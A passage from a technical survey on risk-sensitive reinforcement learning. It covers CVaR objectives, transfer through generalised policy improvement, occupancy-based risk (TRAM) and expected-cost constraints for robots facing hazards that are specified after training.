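Some distributional agents choose actions this way. They store the distribution of remaining returns for each action, so they can easily take the action with the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, show that this common rule can miss the policy with the best static CVaR even when that policy needs no memory of past rewards. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in for illustration, half of all runs return 1 immediately. The rest reach a choice between a certain 0.01 and an even chance of 0 or 1. At a level of 40%, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 at that point, so the agent takes the 0.01, and its CVaR from the start is 0.01. If it always took the gamble, only a quarter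 of all runs would return 0, and its CVaR from the start would be 0.375.

### Applying CVaR at every step

Nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, has a Bellman equation by definition:

D(s, a) = CVaR_α[r + D(s′, π(s′))]

The agent starts at the end of the run and works backwards. At each step, it takes the CVaR of the immediate reward plus the nested value of the next state. Monotonicity and cash invariance are then enough for the earlier induction proof to hold, so the GPI policy's nested CVaR is at least as high as that of the best source policy, with the same allowance for errors. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derives equations of this type for a class of nested measures and proves that repeated policy improvement converges in discounted problems.

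Discounting is easier to handle with CVaR than with entropic utility. CVaR is positively homogeneous, so multiplying later returns by γ multiplies their CVaR by γ and leaves the agent's caution unchanged. The agent therefore does not have to include the accumulated discount in its state.

In the example, policy A has a nested CVaR of 5 and policy B has one of 4. GPI follows A and gets a nested CVaR of 5, as the guarantee requires. But its static CVaR is also 5, and B would have achieved 6. The guarantee holds because the objective has changed from static to nested CVaR.

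Nested CVaR is often more cautious than static CVaR. B's score of 4 is based on the worse half of the worse half, which is the worst quarter of all runs. At a level of 5%, two random steps can make the score depend on the worst 0.25% of runs, and three steps on the worst 0.0125%. In another example from Lim and Malik, an action returns 0 if two things both go wrong, and 1 otherwise. If each has a probability of 0.5 and the level is 40%, the action's static CVaR is 0.375 but its nested CVaR is 0. An agent that maximises nested CVaR would therefore prefer a guaranteed return of 0.01.

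Lim and Malik show that the nested measure can also be too optimistic. Suppose the CVaR level is 50% and 40% of runs return 0. The other 60% reach a state from which one run in six returns 0 and the rest return 10. Exactly half of all runs return 0, so the static CVaR is 0. The nested CVaR is 6.67 at the second state and 1.33 at the start, so it isn't a lower bound on static CVaR.

Nesting CVaR makes α harder to interpret. An operator can understand a requirement on "the average of the worst 5% of runs" and check it against records, but the nested score depends on when the agent learns the outcomes of chance events. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) focuses on static CVaR and notes that static measures are often more intuitive, although nested ones have natural Bellman equations.

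Nested CVaR also lacks a quick way to evaluate policies on new tasks. Which next states count as the worst depends on the reward weights w, so the agent generally has to repeat the evaluation for each new task. Gimelfarb and colleagues say their theory could extend to utilities applied at every step, but that evaluating policies in practice remains an open problem for such utilities.

### Restoring the guarantee with a threshold

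To keep static CVaR, the agent can use the earlier formula that writes it as a maximum over thresholds, here called b:

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / α }

For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise an ordinary expectation, the average shortfall of the return below b. But the shortfall depends on the whole return, so the agent has to track the reward it has already received.

It can do this by adding the remaining threshold to the state. The threshold starts at b, and each reward r reduces it to b − r. With discounting, the new threshold is (b − r)/γ. In an undiscounted task, the agent receives a single penalty at the end of the run, equal to whatever positive threshold remains. With the enlarged state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives this reduction and conditions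 under which an optimal policy exists.

The original GPI theorem now applies. Let Lᵢ(s, b, a) be the average shortfall when the agent takes action a in state s with remaining threshold b and then follows source policy i. At each step, the agent compares Lᵢ across all actions and source policies and takes the action with the lowest value. The theorem guarantees that the stitched policy's average shortfall is no greater than that of any source policy.

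The guarantee for CVaR follows in two steps. Let source k have the highest CVaR from the start, and set b to its value at risk, the threshold at which the formula gives its CVaR. Then

CVaR of the stitched policy ≥ b − L_stitched/α ≥ b − L_k/α = CVaR of source k

The first inequality holds because CVaR is the maximum over all thresholds, and the second because stitching does not increase the shortfall at b.

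In the example, B has the highest CVaR from the start, and its value at risk is 8. The agent reaches x with a remaining threshold of 8. Policy A always falls short of this threshold by 3, while B falls short by 4 half the time, an average shortfall of 2. The agent therefore follows B, and the agent's CVaR is 8 − (0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 6.

The choice of b matters. Lim and Malik describe a procedure, suggested by Bäuerle and Ott, that finds the best policy for one threshold, resets the threshold to that policy's value at risk and repeats. In the example, a starting threshold of 5 leads to A, whose value at risk is also 5, so the procedure stops there. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead evaluate a grid of starting thresholds. They track the remaining threshold with its sign reversed, which they call "stock".

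They state that if the average shortfall is within ε of the best possible and the grid spacing is ε, the CVaR is within 4ε of the best. This bound appears to omit the division by α. A policy that returns −20ε in 5% of runs and 0 otherwise has an average shortfall within ε of a policy that always returns 0, but its 5% CVaR is worse by 20ε. The same factor of 1/α multiplies the error allowance for GPI. Over the 36 steps of the grid example, errors of ε in the shortfalls could worsen the average shortfall by 72ε and the 5% CVaR by 1,440ε.

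Ávila Pires and colleagues apply GPI directly to the enlarged state. At each combination of state and stock, their version follows the stored policy with the best score there. The designer can train the policies for different objectives and combine them for a new one, provided the new objective meets the theory's conditions. Average shortfall meets these conditions with or without discounting, but CVaR does not when it is used directly to choose each action.

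### Behaviour after a bad start

An agent that tracks a threshold may make different choices in the same state. Suppose it starts with a threshold of 20 and reaches the junction between the safe and hazardous routes.

| Earned before the junction | Remaining threshold | Average shortfall, safe route | Average shortfall, hazardous route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 4.26 |

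The agent takes the safe route after earning 10, but the hazardous one after earning only 5. After earning 5, every possible outcome leaves its total below the threshold. The shortfall there is linear in the return, so minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average return. CVaR averages the returns within the tail, and this run is already certain to be in it. Lim and Malik point out that an agent can also take more risk after earning a lot, because its total may stay above the threshold even after a loss.

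This behaviour is correct if the designer cares about the average of the worst runs, but unwelcome if the −100 stands for a wrecked robot and the earlier loss was only a delay. An agent that uses nested CVaR at 5% would take the safe route in both cases, because cash invariance removes past rewards from the comparison.

### What the stored policies must provide

The agent needs average shortfalls for many thresholds, because b can vary and each reward changes how much of it remains. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 50 thresholds, a lookup table for a source policy holds 200,000 average shortfalls, compared with 4,000 entries for average returns.

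If a source policy ignores past rewards, the agent can store one return distribution for each state and action and use it to calculate the average shortfall at any threshold b. But the policy with the best static CVaR often depends on past rewards, so its return distribution changes with the remaining threshold. Lim and Malik warn that learning directly in the enlarged state can use data poorly, because the agent may have to experience the same transition under many thresholds.

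Their own method keeps a single distribution for each state and action, and tracks the threshold only when choosing actions. They prove that, with exact distributions, it follows the optimal policy if that policy is unique and does not depend on past rewards. It remains an open question whether learning always converges to those distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead give the stock to a neural network as an extra input. By changing the starting stock, they got one trained agent to reach different chosen scores in the Atari game Pong, which suggests that one network can cover a range of thresholds.

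For transfer, the agent must also predict these shortfalls for new reward weights. This requires the joint distribution of the feature totals, or a distribution over occupancies like the one that Wiltzer and colleagues learn. The mean and covariance in RaSF are not enough, because the hazardous route and its mirror image have the same mean and variance but average shortfalls of 2.16 and 0 at a threshold of 8.

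For a single task, an agent could estimate the average shortfall at any threshold by sampling returns from the flow model of Dong and colleagues. They report success rates, but these do not measure how accurately the samples reproduce the worst 5% of returns.

### Disasters missing from the sample

The threshold method restores the guarantee only if the agent's estimates are accurate, which is difficult to achieve when disasters are rare. A disaster with a 2% probability has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, chance of not occurring in 50 independent runs. If it doesn't occur, the agent estimates the hazardous route's 5% CVaR as 13 instead of −32.2.

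Choosing the maximum makes this error more likely to affect which policy is selected. Suppose the library has five source policies, each with the same 2% chance of disaster, and the agent tests each one in 50 separate runs. The chance that at least one of them shows no disaster in its runs is 1 − (1 − 0.364)⁵, or about 0.90. When this happens, GPI selects such a policy because its estimated CVaR of 13 is the highest. If the library also contains the safe policy, which always returns 10, the agent rejects it about nine times out of ten.

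Adding policies to the library never weakens the guarantee when values are exact, but when they are estimated from samples, each additional hazardous policy raises the chance that at least one has no catastrophes in its sample. With 20 hazardous policies, this is almost certain. Changing the risk measure would not help, because the mean and entropic utility estimated from such a sample are also 13.

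To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster from each of the five policies, the agent needs about 227 runs per policy. It could also test the selected policy on fresh runs before relying on it, but 50 fresh runs would again miss the disaster 36% of the time. A more cautious designer can calculate the highest disaster probability consistent with the data. After 50 runs without a disaster, this is 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. If the probability were that high and each disaster returned −100, the 5% CVaR would be −100.

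### Sampling where the tail is uncertain

If the designer has a simulator that can start from any state, the agent can sample dangerous states directly instead of waiting for complete runs to reach them. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of simulated transitions among states and actions to estimate one policy's CVaR as accurately as possible.

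Their method starts with a pilot, which samples every state–action pair equally often and fits a model to the results. The model gives an estimate of the policy's value at risk and of its average shortfall at each remaining threshold. A backward calculation then finds how far each pilot sample would move the final CVaR estimate. The standard deviation of these effects for a given pair is its tail influence, σ. With n samples of each pair, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

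σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂ + …

For a fixed total, the error is smallest when each pair's number of samples is proportional to its σ. For example, if two pairs have influences of 1 and 3, splitting 100 samples equally gives an error of 0.20, while splitting them 25 and 75 gives 0.16. The method divides most of the remaining budget this way and spreads a small share evenly, in case the pilot underestimated some pairs. The final estimate uses only the new samples.

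Variance alone is a poor guide to allocating samples. Bourigault and colleagues construct tasks in which all the pairs have the same number of visits, mean reward and variance, but only one affects the CVaR. That pair returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 otherwise, while each of the others returns 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. At a level of 10%, the threshold is 1/3, and only that pair's reward can fall below it. With ten pairs, the best allocation has one tenth the error of an equal split.

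They tested the method on CliffWalking, a grid in which a slip can send the agent over a cliff, and on an inventory problem with seasonal demand. Both tests used a CVaR level of 10%, with 400 samples per state–action pair on the grid and 1,200 per sampled component in the inventory problem. The table shows the reduction in mean squared error compared with other ways to allocate the same total number of transitions, including those used in the pilot. The inventory percentages come from the reported error ratios.

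| Alternative | CliffWalking | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in proportion to estimated visits | 41% | 28% |
| Samples in proportion to influence on the mean | 18% | 24% |
| Complete runs | 76% | 70% |

The comparison with complete runs is not entirely equal, because the method needs a simulator that can restart anywhere and complete runs do not. Bourigault and colleagues specified 18 variants of the inventory problem before running any simulations, and the method had a lower error than both complete runs and visit-based sampling in all 18.

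The pilot can miss a rare disaster too, and the method then gives the dangerous pair too few samples. In tests where language models answered multiple-choice questions and reviewed their own answers, this led to 1.38 and 1.77 times the error of equal sampling for two of the six models. An "anchored" version, which averages the method's allocation with one based on estimated visits, reduced the error to 5.6–9.3% of equal sampling's. Anchoring helps only if the pilot shows that the policy often visits the dangerous pair. In a separate test where every pair mattered equally, the original method had more than four times the error of equal sampling, and the anchored version had about 1.5 to 2 times.

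Bourigault and colleagues also identify a case in which a special tail score is unnecessary. If a policy returns less than the highest possible return x* with a probability below α, then

CVaR = (E[R] − (1 − α)x*) / α

The formula contains only the mean and constants, so the samples that best estimate the mean also best estimate CVaR. For the same reason, CVaR ranks two policies in the same order as the mean does if both usually reach the same maximum and fail less often than α. A designer who wants CVaR to distinguish a rare severe failure from a more frequent mild one has to choose α below the failure rates.

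Tail-influence sampling evaluates one fixed policy, but a GPI agent must evaluate every policy in its library. Since the source policies share the same dynamics, samples of one transition can help evaluate every policy that uses it. If the five hazardous policies all cross the same hazard, an agent that combines their 250 runs in one model has only a 0.6% chance of never sampling the disaster. If each policy crosses a different hazard, combining the runs does not help.

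## Hazards specified only after training

Mean return, CVaR and entropic utility are all computed from returns, so they reflect a hazard only if the reward function penalises it. An operator may learn of a hazard only after training, for instance when a spill closes an aisle in the warehouse where a robot works. The robot's stored policies are still useful, but their returns do not show which of them take it through the spill. To choose among them, the operator needs a measure of risk that depends on which states each policy visits.

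### Risk as a function of occupancy

A policy's occupancy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's exposure to a danger zone is the sum of the shares of all the states in that zone. With γ = 0.95, a robot that is in the zone at steps 6, 7 and 8 of every run has an exposure of 0.05 × (0.95⁶ + 0.95⁷ + 0.95⁸) ≈ 0.105.

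In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020) treat risk as a function ρ of the occupancy and call it "caution". The table lists their main examples.

| Risk | Definition | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | −log(τ − exposure) | exposure close to a limit τ |
| Peak exposure | the largest exposure to any of several zones | time in the worst zone |
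| Local volatility | variance of a single reward drawn from the occupancy | rewards that differ from step to step |
| Divergence | sum of d × log(d/d̄) | behaviour unlike a trusted reference d̄ |

The barrier rises slowly at first, then without bound as exposure approaches the limit τ. With τ = 0.05, it is 3.0 at zero exposure, 4.6 at 0.04 and 6.9 at 0.049.

Finding the policy with the best average reward is a linear program whose unknowns are the occupancies. Zhang and colleagues subtract c times the risk from the objective. If the risk is a convex function of the occupancy, the problem can still be solved efficiently. This formulation also avoids the difficulty with time consistency, because the solver chooses the whole occupancy at once instead of working backwards from the end of a run.

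Like successor features, occupancy averages over runs. A policy that spends 2% of every run in the danger zone has the same exposure as one that spends 2% of runs entirely in the zone and the rest outside it. Only a distribution of occupancies, like the one Wiltzer and colleagues learn, would distinguish the two policies. Exposure also differs from the probability of entering the zone. A robot that enters for one step at step 60 of every run is certain to enter, but its exposure is only 0.0023.

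### The case against return variance

Chehade and colleagues apply occupancy-based risk to stored policies in TRAM, which they first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. They give three reasons against using return variance, the risk measure in RaSF's score, when the hazard becomes known only at deployment.

If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, every run has the same return, so the variance of the return is zero even if the route goes through a danger zone. Local volatility can still be positive because it compares the rewards of different steps, but it also counts harmless differences. For example, a robot that earns nothing on the way and 20 at the goal has volatile rewards, although nothing about its run is uncertain.

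Their second reason is that the variance of returns does not show where the agent goes. A route with steady returns may cross the zone, and a safe route's returns may vary for harmless reasons. This objection applies equally to CVaR, entropic utility and the mean, unless being inside the zone is already a feature that the designer can weight negatively.

The third objection is that a risk-averse agent may learn similar, cautious routes on every source task, which leaves GPI little to combine. In a small grid test by Chehade and colleagues, transfer from a library of risk-averse policies produced a cautious path even when the target task contained no risk, while TRAM, which used risk-neutral source policies, took the more rewarding path. When they introduced a risk, TRAM switched to a cautious path.

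They support this objection with a theorem about "hulls". A library's hull contains every occupancy that an agent could obtain by drawing one source policy at random at the start of each run. If the risk-neutral library's hull contains the hulls of all the risk-averse libraries, then for any new risk it also contains an occupancy at least as good as any in theirs. But Chehade and colleagues state that risk-neutral training does not guarantee this condition. It would probably fail in the grid of Gimelfarb and colleagues, where risk-averse training produced one safe route and one hazardous route, whereas a risk-neutral agent prefers the hazardous route in every task. A designer who wants a varied library therefore has to check that its policies differ, however they were trained.

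### How TRAM chooses an action

TRAM keeps the source policies fixed and changes only how the agent scores them:

1. Before deployment, the designer estimates each source policy's occupancy under the target task's dynamics.
2. The operator specifies a risk ρ, and the agent stores one number, ρⱼ, for each source policy j.
3. The operator can remove every source whose risk exceeds a chosen tolerance. If none remains, the agent does not run.
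4. In each state, the agent calculates Qⱼ(s, a) − cρⱼ for every remaining source and every action, where Qⱼ is the expected return on the target task.
5. It takes the action with the highest score and repeats the calculation in the next state.

Successor features can supply Qⱼ, so each score takes one dot product and one subtraction. Suppose source 1 has a value of 12 and an exposure of 0.04, while source 2 has a value of 10 and no exposure. With c = 100, their scores are 8 and 10, so the agent follows source 2. It would follow source 1 if c were below 50.

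The value Qⱼ changes from state to state, but the penalty cρⱼ does not. This makes the method fast, but the penalty can be out of date. After the agent has passed the hazard, source 1 still loses 4 points for it. The opposite error, a penalty of zero for a hazard that lies ahead, is more serious.

### What the bounds promise

The theory behind TRAM assumes exact values and risks, fixed dynamics, and source policies that are each optimal for their own task. Chehade and colleagues first prove that the stitched policy's expected return satisfies

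Q(s, a) ≥ maxⱼ [Qⱼ(s, a) − c(ρⱼ − ρ_min)]

where ρ_min is the lowest stored risk. The proof follows the original GPI argument. Lowering all later values by a constant lowers the current value by γ times that constant, so the penalty cannot grow as the argument moves back through the run. For the source with the lowest risk, the penalty in the formula is zero. TRAM therefore earns at least as much on average as the source policy that looks safest.

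They then compare TRAM with the policy that has the highest expected return on the target task, whose value is Q*:

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ minⱼ Cⱼ(s, a) + 2Lc

Cⱼ adds up the differences between the target's rewards and source task j's rewards along the paths of the best target policy and source policy j. A single changed reward in a place that neither policy visits therefore adds nothing to Cⱼ, but it can make the bound of Barreto and colleagues useless, because that bound uses the largest difference anywhere.

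L is the most that the risk can change per unit of total difference between two occupancies. For exposure, L is ½, so with c = 100 the last term is 100, far more than the values of 10 and 12 in the example. L can be much larger for a barrier, up to 50 if exposure can come within 0.01 of the limit.

When both policies' values include their own risk penalties, the last term doubles to 4Lc. The extra 2Lc bounds the difference between any two policies' penalties, so it applies even to a policy that ignores the hazard entirely. Chehade and colleagues say that the bounds guarantee neither the lowest possible risk nor compliance with a fixed limit.

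### A hazard that appears after a switch

An invented example shows how TRAM can enter a hazard that every source policy avoids. A robot has two source policies, and its reward does not depend on the danger zone. From the start, source A reaches a junction x at step 5 and then takes a long way round the zone. Source B takes another route and never visits x. But from x, B would drive straight through the zone, because that is the shortest way to the goal.

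| | Stored exposure | Score at the start | Score at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Source B | 0 | 8 | 15 |

Both stored exposures are zero because neither policy enters the zone when run from the start. The robot sets off along A's route. At x, B has the higher score, so the robot switches to B and crosses the zone at steps 6, 7 and 8. Its exposure is 0.105, and it enters the zone on every run. Raising c has no effect because c multiplies a stored exposure of zero, and a screen that removes risky source policies would keep both A and B.

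Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that switching can change the occupancy and provide a bound on the result. For a convex risk,

risk of the stitched policy ≤ weighted average of the source risks + L × mismatch

The mismatch is the total difference between the stitched policy's occupancy and the same weighted mixture of the sources' occupancies. In the example, the stitched policy spends 0.105 of its time in a zone where no mixture spends any. It therefore spends 0.105 less of its time elsewhere, so the mismatch is at least 0.21. With L = ½, the bound is at least 0.105, so it correctly allows for the danger.

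The mismatch is hard to obtain before deployment because it depends on the stitched policy's occupancy, which the agent can estimate only by running or simulating that policy. Anyone who had that estimate could compute the exposure from it directly. The bound shows where the error comes from, and Chehade and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, but the scoring rule does not use it.

For a risk that adds up over time, such as steps spent in the zone, the agent can avoid the problem by predicting exposure from its current state. From x, source B would spend the next three steps in the zone, so penalising those steps would lower its score. A barrier or a divergence is harder to handle this way because it depends on the whole occupancy and is not a sum of per-step contributions.

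### Tests of TRAM

In the robot-arm experiment, the library held four risk-neutral policies trained on different goals. Chehade and colleagues then set a new goal and a danger zone, used c = 5, and counted a failure whenever the tip of the arm entered the zone. Over 100 tests, TRAM reduced the failure rate from 85% to 26%, but the arm finished slightly further from its goal than under risk-neutral transfer.

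The larger test used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for safe-learning research. A robot had to reach a goal without entering a circular barrier that the operator specified after training. Over 1,000 episodes, risk-neutral GPI entered the barrier with probability 0.502 and TRAM with probability 0.209. RaSF improved only modestly on GPI.

Chehade and colleagues also tested simplified versions of two constrained methods, SafeDSR and SFT-CoP. They froze the SafeDSR version, so it could not fully rescore behaviour for the new barrier. The SFT-CoP version stopped performing the task properly, and they left it out of one of the two comparisons. These results are weak evidence of how the original methods would perform.

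A separate experiment, with a different goal, compared TRAM with a policy trained specifically for the new task using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. The training target was for at most 10% of episodes to enter the barrier. TRAM's library contained 39 source policies, and the risk stored for each was its probability of entering the barrier rather than a function of its occupancy. Each evaluation covered 300 episodes, and the TRAM figures are averages of three evaluations.

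| Policy | Reached the goal | Entered the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO, trained on the task | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

At the two lower penalties, TRAM entered the barrier more often than PPO and reached the goal less often. At the highest penalty, it entered the barrier less often but rarely reached the goal. As with the cautious baseline in Gimelfarb and colleagues' arm experiment, the low failure count may partly reflect the robot not reaching its goal. PPO also missed its own safety target by a wide margin, so neither method was both safe and successful.

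The penalties are so large because the source policies' values run from about 100 to 100,000, while the stored risk is a probability. A larger c did not always make the robot safer. With a barrier of radius 0.30, doubling c from 128,000 to 256,000 raised the share of episodes in which the robot entered it from 45.0% to 55.3%. Chehade and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited number of episodes and to switching between source policies with similar risks. The increase here is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance alone probably does not explain it.

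Switching between source policies during an episode also has benefits. With a logarithmic penalty on the probability of entering a smaller barrier, TRAM reached the goal in 72% of episodes and entered the barrier in 22%. When the robot had to keep one source policy for the whole episode, the closest result was reaching the goal in 46% of episodes and entering the barrier in 29%. The safest single policy entered the barrier in only 3.3% of episodes but reached the goal in just 13%.

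PPO took about 40 minutes to train on the new task. TRAM needs no such training, but it does need estimates of risk. A simulated run of one source policy took about 0.94 seconds, so fifty runs of each of the 39 policies would take about half an hour in sequence, or less than a minute with all the policies running in parallel. If the stored risk is the probability of entering a barrier, the designer must repeat these runs whenever the barrier moves. Storing occupancy instead avoids the repeat runs, because the designer only has to add up the shares inside the new zone.

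Chehade and colleagues also tried the scoring rule on text. Two 7-billion-parameter language models served as source policies, and the system chose between their continuations token by token. A reward model supplied the value, and the penalty measured how far each model's next-token probabilities departed from those of a safe reference model. The system got its highest reward-model score without the penalty, but GPT-4 more often preferred the answers produced with the penalty. The penalty concerns only the next token, not an occupancy, and Chehade and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover this test. They also do not fully specify the decoding and judging settings, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

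### Limits on expected cost

An operator can set a limit on harm and let the algorithm find the penalty weight, instead of choosing a weight c directly. A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for each step inside a danger zone. The agent maximises expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a budget b. The usual method subtracts the cost, multiplied by λ, from the reward, and raises λ when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it when the agent is below the budget.

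Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, combined this method with GPI and called the result SFT-CoP. They assume that the reward and the cost are both weighted sums of the same features, so one set of successor features predicts both:

Q_reward = ψᵀw_reward and Q_cost = ψᵀw_cost

The agent takes the action with the highest value of Q_reward − λQ_cost over all source policies. Feng and colleagues write the limit as a minimum amount of safe behaviour, which is equivalent. Unlike TRAM's stored risk, Q_cost depends on the current state and action. In the switching example, source B's discounted cost from x is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ ≈ 2.71. At x, source B scores 15 − 2.71λ and source A scores 13, so the robot stays with source A whenever λ is above about 0.74.

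To estimate λ, the agent starts from zero and picks the source policy with the best combined value in its current state. If that policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, the agent raises λ, and otherwise it lowers it. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller changes. Feng and colleagues prove that λ converges to the best multiplier for random mixtures of the source policies. (Their printed update uses the reward where the derivation requires the safety value.)

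With a budget of 1, the estimate at x converges to 0.74, where A and B tie. The best mixture within the budget would follow B in 37% of runs and A in the rest. An agent that makes the same choice every time cannot reproduce this mixture. If it breaks the tie in favour of B, its expected cost is 2.71, well over the budget. Feng and colleagues leave open whether a comparable guarantee holds for randomised policies.

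At the start, neither source has any expected cost, so λ is zero. The robot avoids the zone only if it estimates λ again by the time it reaches x. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' four-room test, where estimating λ less often led to more failures, although still fewer than fixing it at 0 or 1. A drawback of estimating again is that their rule applies the same limit on future cost each time, so an agent that has already incurred a cost gets a fresh budget.

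The theorem bounds the loss in combined value, which is the reward minus λ times the cost above the budget. The bound grows with the error in λ and with how much the tasks differ in their rewards and constraints. Since a higher reward can offset a higher cost, an agent can have a small loss and still exceed the budget.

Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP in the four rooms, on the robot arm and on a customised SafetyGym task, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal without entering unsafe regions. It generally failed less often during training than risk-neutral successor features and RaSF, and it far outperformed two constrained methods that learned each task separately. But when the danger zones caused failures with probabilities of only 5% or 3.5%, as in Gimelfarb and colleagues' experiments, SFT-CoP was about as safe as RaSF. Constraints also had an advantage in a separate test, where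 Feng and colleagues added objects that gave a positive reward 5% of the time. RaSF did not collect these objects because their uncertain reward increased the variance, which a cost limit does not penalise.

### Adapting to a new cost map

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, address a related problem with a single policy instead of a library. Their method, SafeDSR, also predicts reward and cost from shared successor features and chooses actions by Q_reward − λQ_cost. After each episode, it updates the multiplier:

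λ ← max(0, λ + η × (episode cost − b))

With a budget of 5 and a step size η of 0.1, an episode with a cost of 8 raises λ by 0.3. When the danger zones move, the designer can refit only the weights that convert features into costs, using ordinary regression. They can then adjust λ through further runs, or retrain the whole model if the old behaviour no longer suits the new map.

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR on simulated mazes with a budget of 5. An episode counted as a success if the agent reached the goal without exceeding the budget. With one room, the best alternatives succeeded more than 80% of the time and SafeDSR about 70%. Only SafeDSR exceeded 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR for this work but ran most of the alternatives with default settings, so the comparison favours SafeDSR.

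They then changed the shape of the danger zone. In the hardest case they swapped the safe and dangerous areas, so the agent had to cross places it had learned to avoid. SafeDSR still found a route. But further training sometimes made the agent perform worse unless they had first trained the feature network on random positions from the whole maze. They suspect that the network had no good features for areas the agent had avoided. This gives some support to Chehade and colleagues' third objection, since caution during training can leave an agent poorly prepared for a different hazard.

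### Why an average limit need not limit the tail

Both constrained methods limit expected cost, but like average return, expected cost can look acceptable even when a few runs are disastrous. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 98% of runs and 50 in the other 2%. Its expected cost is 1, so it satisfies a budget of 1, but the worst 5% of its runs cost 20 on average. A policy that costs exactly 1 on every run has the same expected cost, so neither the constraint nor the multiplier distinguishes the two.

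The limit partly restricts the tail. If costs are never negative, the average over the worst fraction α of runs is at most the expected cost divided by α. An operator who wants the worst 5% of runs to cost no more than 1 on average could set the expected-cost budget at 0.05. This would meet the requirement but would often be far too strict, because it would also rule out a policy that costs exactly 1 every time.

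In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) call a policy tail-safe only if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the budget. They test five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks to find policies that meet the budget on average but not in the tail, and then study when training can correct this without reducing return. Girstl and colleagues' success rate is also more informative than a mean because it reflects how many episodes exceed the budget. However, like value at risk, it treats a cost of 6 and a cost of 500 as the same failure.

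*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) replace the limit on expected cost with a limit on CVaR, here the average cost of the highest-cost runs. Combining such a limit with GPI would take more than a new multiplier, because the mean successor features in SFT-CoP do not determine a cost's CVaR. The agent would also have to track the cost it has already incurred, as it does with static CVaR of returns.

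## When the new environment behaves differently

TRAM and the guarantees for GPI with mean returns, entropic utility and CVaR all assume that the target task has the same dynamics as the source tasks. If a robot encounters a wet floor or a busier aisle, its stored values no longer match its environment. Tail estimates are especially sensitive to such changes because they depend on small probabilities, which a minor change can double.

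In the invented two-route example, the hazardous route has a mean return of 13 − 113h, where h is the chance of disaster. If h rises from 2% to about 2.7%, this mean falls below the safe route's 10. Each extra percentage point of h lowers the mean by 1.13. It also lowers the 5% CVaR by 22.6, until the CVaR reaches its minimum of −100 at h = 5%.

### Risk aversion and wrong probabilities

A risk-averse score offers some protection against such changes, because CVaR and entropic utility are both worst-case averages over alternative probabilities. For CVaR,

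CVaR_α[R] = min over Q of E_Q[R]

where Q ranges over the distributions that multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α. If the dynamics change but no run becomes more than 20 times as likely, the policy's new mean return is therefore at least its old 5% CVaR, which is −32.2 for the hazardous route.

Entropic utility has a penalty in place of the limit. For β below zero,

U_β[R] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| }

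KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy of Q from the original distribution P, the average of log(Q/P) under Q. To see why the formula holds, let Q* be the distribution that reweights each run in proportion to exp(βR). Substituting the definitions gives, for every Q,

E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| = U_β[R] + KL(Q‖Q*)/|β|

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is the entropic utility. Gimelfarb and colleagues print a maximum instead, which would give the hazardous route a score of 13.2 at β = −0.1, more than its best possible return.

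The formula with the minimum also bounds the mean return in a changed environment:

new mean ≥ U_β[R] − KL(Q‖P)/|β|

Suppose the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 3%, which gives a relative entropy of 0.0022. At β = −0.005, the bound is 9.985 − 0.443 = 9.54, close to the true new mean of 9.61. At β = −0.1, the bound is still correct, but it is about −60.9, so it gives little information about the mean.

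Both bounds limit how low the mean return can fall in the new environment, but not how bad the tail can be. Suppose the disaster had a probability of only 0.1% in the old environment. The hazardous route's 5% CVaR was then 10.74, so even an agent that maximised CVaR would have taken it. If the probability rises to 2%, the mean is 10.74, which satisfies the bound, but the 5% CVaR falls to −32.2. To preserve a guarantee on the 5% CVaR even if any run's probability doubles, a designer has to evaluate policies at 2.5% in the old environment. In general, if any run can become up to k times as likely, the designer has to divide α by k.

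Neither measure protects against an outcome that was impossible in the original environment. Multiplying a probability of zero by twenty still gives zero, and the relative entropy is infinite if Q includes an outcome that P excludes. The safe route therefore scores 10 at every α and every β, no matter how easily the new environment could make it dangerous.

### Whole runs and single steps

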